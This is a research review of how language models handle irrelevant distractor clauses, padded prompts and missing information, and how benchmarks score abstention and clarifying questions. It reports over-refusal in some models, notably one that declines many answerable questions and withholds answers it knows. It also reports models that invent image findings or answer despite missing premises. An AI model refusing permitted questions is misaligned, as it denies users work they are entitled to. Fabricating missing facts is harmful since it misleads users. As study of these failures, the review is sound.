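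The objection is fair, but it applies to some clauses more than others. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so 190 is the better answer, though someone might understandably hesitate. In another problem, the question is how much more ten loaves at 9 dollars each cost than ten muffins at 3 dollars each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The difference is 60 dollars, but o1-mini and o1-preview counted only the food left after the donation and answered 39. A person could easily do the same, because the word "if" makes the donation sound like a condition of the question.

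A third problem gives current prices, mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. The word "now" makes the correct answer unambiguously 291 dollars. o1-preview took 10 per cent off every price and answered 261.90, which is last year's cost.

Models may also have learned from school exercises that every number in a problem has a use. Shi and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the models to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". With step-by-step solutions, the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy each model had lost. It should have helped more if the models had used the extra sentence only because they assumed it mattered. But these were old models, and they may not have followed the instruction well.

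Irrelevant information misleads people too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it made children and some adults worse at solving problems. A wrong answer to the kiwi problem is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason at all.

### The same number in a neutral sentence

Adding a clause also makes the problem longer and introduces a new number, and either could lower the score. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They first had to rebuild the test because the original GSM-NoOp was never public. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible but did not change the answer.

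They then wrote two controls of matching length, one with the same number in a neutral description and one with no digits. They also tested problems with an extra clause that does require another calculation. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each addition when the models reasoned step by step without worked examples.

| Addition | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
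|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text without digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral text with the same number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Irrelevant clause that seems relevant | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Clause that requires another calculation | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

Added length alone barely lowered performance, and an extra number lowered it a little. Most of the drop came from the added clause seeming relevant. All three models also did worse when they had to ignore such a clause than when they had to carry out an extra step, so the drop can't be due to a general difficulty with longer problems.

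Gemma2-9B lost 30 points in the new test but 57 in the original study. The new test used different clauses and no worked examples, so the size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on how the test is set up.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where the error arises in Llama 3.3 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They took problems that the model solved with the neutral sentence but failed with the misleading clause. One layer at a time, they replaced the model's internal representation of the misleading version with that of the neutral one. Up to layer 22, the swap fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect.

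Their other experiments suggest that, between those layers, the model selects which operations to perform. They conclude that the clause makes the model choose the wrong operations, rather than misread the problem or get the arithmetic wrong. This fits the kiwi answers, where every calculation is correct but one subtraction doesn't belong.

To test this, they doubled the output of 134 attention heads in those layers that worked against using the clause. This corrected 51 per cent of the failures. Doubling about as many random heads from other layers corrected 19 per cent, so some failures were probably borderline enough for almost any disturbance to reverse them. Doubling the heads that favoured using the clause still corrected 33 per cent. The layers therefore seem to matter, but the heads don't divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones.

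### Later reasoning models

Reasoning before answering seems to help. In the original test, o1-preview lost 15 points and GPT-4o lost 32. In Golsefid's tests of irrelevant sentences, the later reasoning model o4-mini did almost as well as it did on the original problems, while GPT-4o mini did much worse.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* addressed the relevance objection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. An Opus model and GPT-5.5 labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and the test used only those that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant. The paper's favourable conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is therefore based on a test that is less open to this objection than the original.

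It is probably also easier. The filter may have removed the most tempting clauses along with the unfair ones, and Opus 4.6 had to ignore distractors it had written itself. Scoring an older model such as GPT-4o on the same clauses would help show how much of the improvement comes from the newer models.

### A steady average and unsteady answers

The relevance objection can't apply to meaningless text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues put strings of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA.

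A program generated 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, excluding any that resembled common English words, and combined them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Each context was sent as a separate message before the question. At temperature 1.0, each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each context. GPT-5.4 mini graded the responses.

The main tests switched reasoning off or, for models that don't allow this, used the lowest setting. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro. The last two columns show instability (the average change per question, up or down) and worst-tail degradation, both in percentage points after subtracting the noise floor.

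| Model | Score without added text | Change in average | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
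| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4's average fell by only 2.1 points, but its success rate on the 50 worst-affected questions fell by 26.2. When the researchers used half of the responses to choose the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the fall, it was 29.0 points (95 per cent interval 19.9 to 38.1).

The average obscures this because other questions became easier. Before the noise correction, GPT-4.1's gains and losses cancelled out, at about 3.2 points of its average each. GPT-5.4's gains of about 2.3 points offset only part of its losses of about 4.4. Some of the movement in both directions is noise.

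GPT-5.5 was steadier overall. Its worst tenth fell by no more than 12.2 points on any benchmark, while GPT-5.4's fell by 21.7 on GPQA and 18.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.4's fall was slightly smaller, at 7.4 points against 11.0, but its score had less room to fall because it originally answered only 31 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The average score also changed in some cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. The pseudo-words can't have given Gemini any information about graduate-level science. They may have changed how it approached the questions, but the scores alone don't explain the gain.

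Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions where its success rate changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62 per cent of the new errors were mistakes in calculation or bookkeeping. On SimpleQA, 96 per cent were factual errors.

### Different questions for different models

The pseudo-words affected almost entirely different questions in each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because the researchers estimate that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as at least 0.22. Two models' lists of their 50 most harmed questions share about eight questions on average, compared with five expected by chance.

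A tester therefore can't use one model to predict which questions will cause errors in another. Three models flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or incomplete, but their flags didn't correlate with the size or direction of the changes in GPT-5.4's results. Its results tended to change somewhat more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong (a correlation of 0.21), but they were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

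This effect looks more like a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt than like distraction, since pseudo-words contain nothing that could be mistaken for part of the problem. Such sensitivity also appears when testers add spaces or quotation marks. The kind of text still made some difference. GPT-5.4 also received random tokens, web pages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges. The exchanges caused the most instability, perhaps because they looked most like the task. The changes from different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, so the affected questions partly overlapped.

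### Length, training and reasoning effort

Even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability. Longer contexts generally caused more, but the fall in GPT-5.5's worst tenth levelled off after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. GPT-5.4's changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with little added text is therefore a poor guide to which questions a model will fail after a long document.

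Training that improves a model's scores can also make the model more sensitive to added text. In tests on the original MMLU with 1,000 tokens of added text, the basic version of Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5 per cent, and its worst tenth fell by 24.5 points. The version trained to follow instructions scored 78.5 per cent, but its worst tenth fell by 40.7 points. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The higher-scoring versions also had more correct answers to lose, which may explain part of the difference in Gemma.

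Reasoning reduced the problem considerably. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut the fall in its worst tenth on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA the fall shrank less, from 11.8 to 7.6 points, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't remember. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the low setting removed most of its gap with GPT-5.5, so the figure of 26.2 points doesn't describe GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on.

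More reasoning did not fully remove the effect. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the fall in the worst tenth for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few of the calculation errors that had been most common before, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

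## Do models notice when needed information is missing?

Models often notice that a question lacks a fact they need, but many answer it anyway. In tests from 2025, training a model to reason before answering usually made this worse. Several of the newest models rarely miss a gap, but some of them also decline many questions that other models can answer.

Removing an input changes the correct response, as it did when the shop problem lost its delivery charge. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* defines a missing premise by counting the answers that follow from the text:

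|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

Here P is the full set of premises, P′ is the same set with one removed, Q is the question, and F is the set of answers that follow logically. The only answer that follows is 111 euros if the text gives the delivery charge, but any total of 96 euros or more is possible if it doesn't.

A model can still respond usefully when a problem lacks needed information. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort responses to such problems into five kinds and give each a value, which they use as a reward in training.

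| Response to the shop problem | Kind | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "What does delivery cost?" | Asks for the fact | 1.0 |
| "96 euros plus the delivery charge." | Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 |
| "The text doesn't say enough to work out a total." | Abstains | 0.3 |
| "Assuming delivery is free, 96 euros." | States an assumption | −0.3 |
| "The total is 111 euros." | Invents the fact silently | −1.0 |

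The values reflect the researchers' order of preference, which suits a user who can reply. The conditional answer would be more useful than a question to someone who won't read the response until the next day.

### Four kinds of gap

A question can lack a definite answer for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Problem | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "A shop buys 12 boxes of paper at 8 euros each and pays for delivery. What is the total cost?" | Ask for the delivery charge |
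| Ambiguous request | "A shop buys 12 boxes of paper at 8 euros each and pays 15 euros for delivery. What did the paper cost?" | Give 96 without delivery and 111 with it |
| False premise | "A shop buys 12 boxes of paper and returns 15 of them. How many are left?" | Point out that the shop can't return 15 of 12 boxes |
| Unknowable fact | "What will this order cost in 2040?" | Say that nobody knows yet |

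Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, distinguish ambiguous requests, which have several readings that can each be answered, from problems with a missing fact, which have one reading and no answer. More detail from the user would resolve either kind, but it wouldn't help when the missing fact is unknowable. A false premise needs to be corrected.

According to *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), a model that gives an answer when needed information is missing is answering a different question from the one the user asked. For example, a model that returns 96 for the order with an unknown delivery charge has in effect assumed that delivery is free.

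### Scoring both halves of a pair

A model that refuses every question gets every incomplete item right. To detect this, testers pair each incomplete item with a complete, answerable version of the same item. Suppose four models each receive 100 complete problems and the 100 incomplete versions of them.

| Model | Complete problems it attempts | Incomplete problems it flags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
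| Always answers | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Refuses 60 per cent at random | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Usually tells them apart | 90 | 80 | 85 |

The last model detects 80 per cent of the gaps and needlessly refuses 10 per cent of the complete problems. A report should give both rates, because the average treats the two mistakes as equally bad. It should also include how many of the attempted problems the model solved.

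Some studies instead report precision, the share of refusals that are justified. For the last model, 80 of 90 refusals were justified, a precision of 89 per cent. But if only ten of every 100 real questions were incomplete, the same model would make eight justified refusals and nine needless ones, and its precision would be 47 per cent.

### Which gaps models notice

Golsefid turned 100 grade-school problems into unanswerable questions of five kinds, and 389 of these questions passed the automatic checks. The table gives the range across the four models tested: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini.

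| Kind of question | Share that the models flagged, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 92 to 95 |
| Fabricated evidence | 78 to 90 |
| Value that nobody can know yet | 36 to 74 |
| Fabricated person or thing | 33 to 67 |
| Impossible premise | 7 to 8 for three models, 47 for Phi-4-mini |

The original problems can serve as answerable controls. o4-mini solved 98 per cent of them, so it needlessly refused at most 2 per cent. Phi-4-mini solved only 72 per cent, so it could have needlessly refused up to 28 per cent, and its better result on impossible premises may partly come from a general tendency to object.

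How models respond to missing information or impossible premises probably depends on whether the calculation can continue. A model can't add a delivery charge it doesn't have, but it can subtract 15 from 12. Golsefid found that when the premises were impossible, the models typically finished the arithmetic and returned a number.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found something similar when six models had to plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. The models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases where the instruction referred to something that wasn't there, but in only 2.6 per cent of cases where it could refer to more than one thing. If a table has two cups on it, a robot can carry out "pick up the cup" with either, so the model can still produce a plan.

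### Reasoning models in 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions involved missing context, unclear requests, false premises, unknown answers, matters of opinion or outdated facts. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence of mathematics and science questions. Doing this to the shop problem would leave only "What is the total cost?"

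In a comparison meant to isolate the effect of reasoning training, two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. With more tokens for reasoning, one of them, s1.1, answered complete problems more accurately, but it abstained no more often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another.

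*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* covers only mathematics and usually removes less information from each problem. Its largest set contains 582 GSM8K problems, each with one number removed. People checked that each problem had become unsolvable. The table gives the percentage of responses in which a model abstained.

| Model | Number removed | Complete twin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0 | 0.5 |
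| s1.1-32B, trained from it to reason | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 0.5 |
| o1 | 55.7 | 0.3 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

These models rarely refused needlessly, so their errors were mostly answers they should have withheld. Both studies include Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1-32B, and in both, s1.1-32B, the reasoning version, abstained less. This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning training than a comparison of GPT-4o with DeepSeek R1, which differ in many other ways. But reasoning training evidently doesn't have to reduce abstention, because o1 abstained slightly more often than any of the non-reasoning models in the study.

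The two studies' rates also aren't comparable because they define abstention and mark responses differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. The other study counts it only if the model identifies the missing premise and then asks for it or declines to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to mark responses, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. The other study used GPT-4o.

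Golsefid's 92 to 95 per cent is about twice GPT-4o's 46.9 per cent, although both tests start from GSM8K. The questions are a more likely cause than newer models, which can't explain the whole difference because one of Golsefid's models was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same generation as GPT-4o. Golsefid's automatic check may have rejected questions whose missing information was well hidden. People checked the other set, and a missing number is easy to overlook when the rest of the problem reads normally.

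### Noticing a gap without reporting it

Reasoning models often express doubt while they work and then give a definite answer. On the GSM8K problems with a number removed, GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek R1 had questioned whether the problem was solvable in 95.5 per cent of its responses. R1 raised this doubt at about the second step on average, but abstained in only 16.5 per cent of responses. It wrote an average of 3,246 tokens for an incomplete problem and 1,226 for a complete one, while GPT-4o wrote about 200 for either.

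The 95.5 per cent figure needs to be compared with the rate on complete problems, since a model that doubted every question would score even higher. Still, other studies also distinguish noticing missing information from abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they identified missing information early but reasoned for at least as long as they did on answerable questions.

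The likely cause is that training often rewards only correct final answers. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has none. Tong and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B in different ways. The missing-premise score is the average of GPT-5's ratings of the model's responses to 274 incomplete problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Missing-premise score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
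|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 |
| Reward for correct answers and for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 |
| Reward for correct answers and for the five kinds of response | 51.7 | 91.5 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at complete problems and much worse at incomplete ones. Most of the recovery came from simply including unanswerable problems. The small advantage of the five-value reward over "I don't know" is less impressive, because the test gives more credit for the same kinds of response that the training rewarded. The method also scored 2.4 points lower on GSM8K than rewarding only correct answers did. Refusals count as errors on GSM8K, so some of that loss may be needless refusal.

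### The newest models

Recent results show that models no longer always answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about land changes in satellite images. Twelve questions had too little evidence for an answer, and each model attempted them three times. The other questions were answerable, some by recognising what an image shows and some by calculation.

| Model | Abstains when evidence is insufficient, of 36 runs | Abstains on recognition questions, in per cent | Abstains on calculation questions, in per cent |
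|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A test of only the twelve unanswerable questions would have given GPT-6 Astra a perfect score and put Claude Opus 5.5 one run behind. The models differed clearly on the answerable questions. Astra usually gave up on recognition questions after about two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts. Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so a lack of evidence can't explain why Astra declined those 12.

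*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions with an option to abstain, then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. OpenAI's Astra abstained on 63.0 per cent of the questions when the correct answer was present, and this rose by only 11.1 points when it was removed. That was still the largest rise of any model; the average was 5 points. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the correct answer was present. Some of Astra's refusals were probably sensible, because a model that doesn't know an Arctic fact has good reason to decline even if one of the options is correct. But because Astra abstained so often on the original questions, its 74 per cent rate on the altered ones is weak evidence that it noticed the change.

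Refusing can also hide partial knowledge. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked 1,800 financial questions about January to September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose among four options, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time. When it could say "I don't know", it did so 96.4 per cent of the time, and 98.4 per cent of its remaining answers were right. If it guessed at random in the forced test whenever it didn't know, it knew about 38 per cent of the answers. The true share could be lower, because the options may not have been equally plausible, but the model seems to have withheld many answers that it could have given with some confidence.

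Other current models still often answer when they should decline. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted correct answers and counted how often models chose a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, choosing a wrong answer 21 per cent of the time on reading comprehension, 38 per cent on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and 54 per cent on medical questions with images. The Qwen models did so at least 90 per cent of the time on every benchmark. Gemini's higher rates on the science and medical questions suggest that noticing the correct answer is missing requires much of the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

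### Choosing the right question

In conversation, noticing a gap is only useful if the model can ask about the right thing. Each incomplete problem in QuestBench can be solved once the model learns one more fact, and the model has to pick from a list the question that would supply it. For the shop problem, it should pick "What does delivery cost?" rather than "How many boxes does the shop buy?", which would waste the user's time.

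Li and colleagues used grade-school mathematics, logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits, and plans for moving stacked blocks. The prompts for these results contained no worked examples.

| Model | Mathematics in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 30.1 | 7.5 |

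Part of the contrast comes from how many variables there were to choose from. The mathematics problems had 3.5 on average, while the logic puzzles had 38 and the planning problems 46.

Li and colleagues also checked whether models failed only because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model then solved. On planning problems, GPT-4o's score for choosing the right question rose from 24.5 to 33.4 per cent, so it still chose wrongly for two thirds of the problems it could solve. Its score on logic puzzles didn't change, because the filter removed none of them. The puzzles have true-or-false answers, and a model had to solve only one of a puzzle's completed versions for the puzzle to be kept, so guessing would often have been enough. The planning result is therefore the stronger evidence that choosing the right question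 is a separate skill from solving the problem.

### A leaderboard that ignores the question

The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 800 items in four categories. In one category, the user's request lacks a value at some point, such as which stock to buy. In another, the tool list temporarily lacks a function that the task needs. Under the leaderboard's definition, the model should ask for what is missing and not call a tool. In AgentPerturb, by contrast, the agents that lost a tool could still finish the task another way, so they didn't need to ask.

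Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the marking program skips this turn. The program compares the model's calls with a reference list, which is empty here, so a model scores the same whether it guesses the stock or asks. If a model that asked then asks again on the next turn to confirm the order, the scripted user doesn't reply and the item fails.

The same requests also appear with nothing missing elsewhere in the benchmark, so Liu and Han could score 223 pairs of answerable and incomplete turns. They checked whether the model tried to make a change, such as placing an order or writing a file, and calculated

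decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns on which it acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back).

Always acting and always holding back both score 50. The table gives results for five of the seven models, in per cent.

| Model | Official score on the incomplete items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
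| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

GPT-5.4 ranks sixth of the seven models by the official score but first by decision accuracy. Its lead is uncertain because the margins of error for the top six models by decision accuracy overlap, but the official score clearly doesn't measure how well models decide whether to ask. The models also make different mistakes. Qwen3.6-27B almost always acts when it should, but it also acts on more than 40 per cent of the incomplete requests.

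Liu and Han then added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act directly without asking. With that line, the model tried to make a change on 22.8 per cent of requests that lacked a value, up from 11.4 per cent, while its official score in that category rose from 31.5 to 45.0 per cent. Its decision accuracy hardly changed, because it also acted more often on complete requests. A developer who tuned a model to this leaderboard could easily make it more likely to act when information is missing.

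Holding back isn't quite the same as asking for the missing information, since a refusal also counts as holding back. But it at least avoids the mistake that is hardest to undo.

### Answers about images that aren't there

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models readily described medical images that nobody had supplied, including signs of disease. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model, was asked which structure a large dark mass on a scan was growing from. The model named the pituitary gland both when the image was blank and when it was an unrelated photograph. The question was also misleading, because it implied that there was a mass to see.

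Sometimes a model's response acknowledges missing information in one part and ignores it in another. *Hearsay* (2026) asked for reasoning in prose and a diagnosis in a separate field. In one condition, 66 per cent of the diagnoses that Claude made up came with prose acknowledging that the image was missing. A hospital program that read only the diagnosis field would miss the warning. That field should allow a value such as "no image", just as the shop's `total` field should allow something other than a number.

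A correct answer without the image may expose a flaw in the test. If the wording reveals the answer, the model doesn't need the image, and the item can't show whether it can read images. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists several such clues, including an unusually specific answer option and a patient description that points to the diagnosis. The paper checks for them by giving models only the text, only the answer options, or the image and options without the question.

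*NeuroQA* (2026) cites Asadi's finding that leading models kept 70 to 99 per cent of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images were removed. Such figures need a comparison with chance. A model that scores 80 per cent with images and 40 per cent without them keeps half its accuracy, but guessing among four options would keep nearly a third. On MedBookVQA, a set of questions from medical textbooks, guessing scores 25 per cent, and the better of two methods without images scored 49.2 per cent. Models can also answer many reading-test questions without the passage. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 96.3 per cent of the questions in RACE, a reading test, with the passage and 67.4 per cent without it.

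Models with similar scores may rely on these clues to different degrees. When *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals, the scores of six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, diverged sharply. Asadi found that models scored markedly lower when told openly to guess without an image than when the prompt let them assume there was one.

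Test designers can look for these clues before publishing. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a model on part of the test's text, without images, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, this raised a small model's score by 17.9 points. After the researchers removed some of the questions that could be answered from such clues, a fine-tuned model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 per cent.

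### When is a default better than a question?

Asking costs the user time, so a model shouldn't ask about every missing detail. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the best guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a user books a meeting room without saying for how long, and nine users in ten want an hour. If a wrong booking takes two minutes to correct, assuming an hour costs 12 seconds on average, while a question might take the user 30 seconds to read and answer. For a payment to an unfamiliar account, even a 1 per cent chance of error could justify the question.

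A model that assumes a sensible default should tell the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, therefore classifies responses to vague requests as asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no awareness of the gap. Tong and colleagues give a stated assumption a negative value, which makes sense for a mathematics problem with no obvious default. That penalty would be too harsh for the meeting-room request, where "I've booked an hour" lets the user correct a wrong assumption at once.

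In software work, often only the user knows the missing detail. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from reports of real programming faults and found that letting agents ask about them improved performance by up to 74 per cent compared with working alone. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise the share of completed tasks by 15.4 percentage points, while clarifying an unclear constraint would raise completion by only 1.2 points and compliance with constraints by 4.5. Asking about the goal therefore seems much more likely to justify interrupting the user than asking about a constraint.

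How often an agent asks also depends on the software that runs it. In AM-Bench, the rate of asking varied about twice as much between software as between models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 points). If two models are tested in different software, a difference in how often they ask may come from the software rather than the models.

Asking questions often isn't by itself a sign of good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) scores agents on vague and complete instructions together and finds that methods that ask at similar rates on the vague ones can differ substantially in overall judgement. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, records the number of questions and the improvement per question, and varies how costly the agent believes a question is.

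Some actions call for confirmation even when the request is complete. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out that an agent on the Berkeley leaderboard fails a turn if it asks for confirmation before deleting something or making a payment. In the leaderboard's basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive action without confirmation. They added a simulated user who replies when an agent asks for confirmation, so the agent can ask first and still complete the task. Adding notes about each tool's effects to its documentation made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tested.
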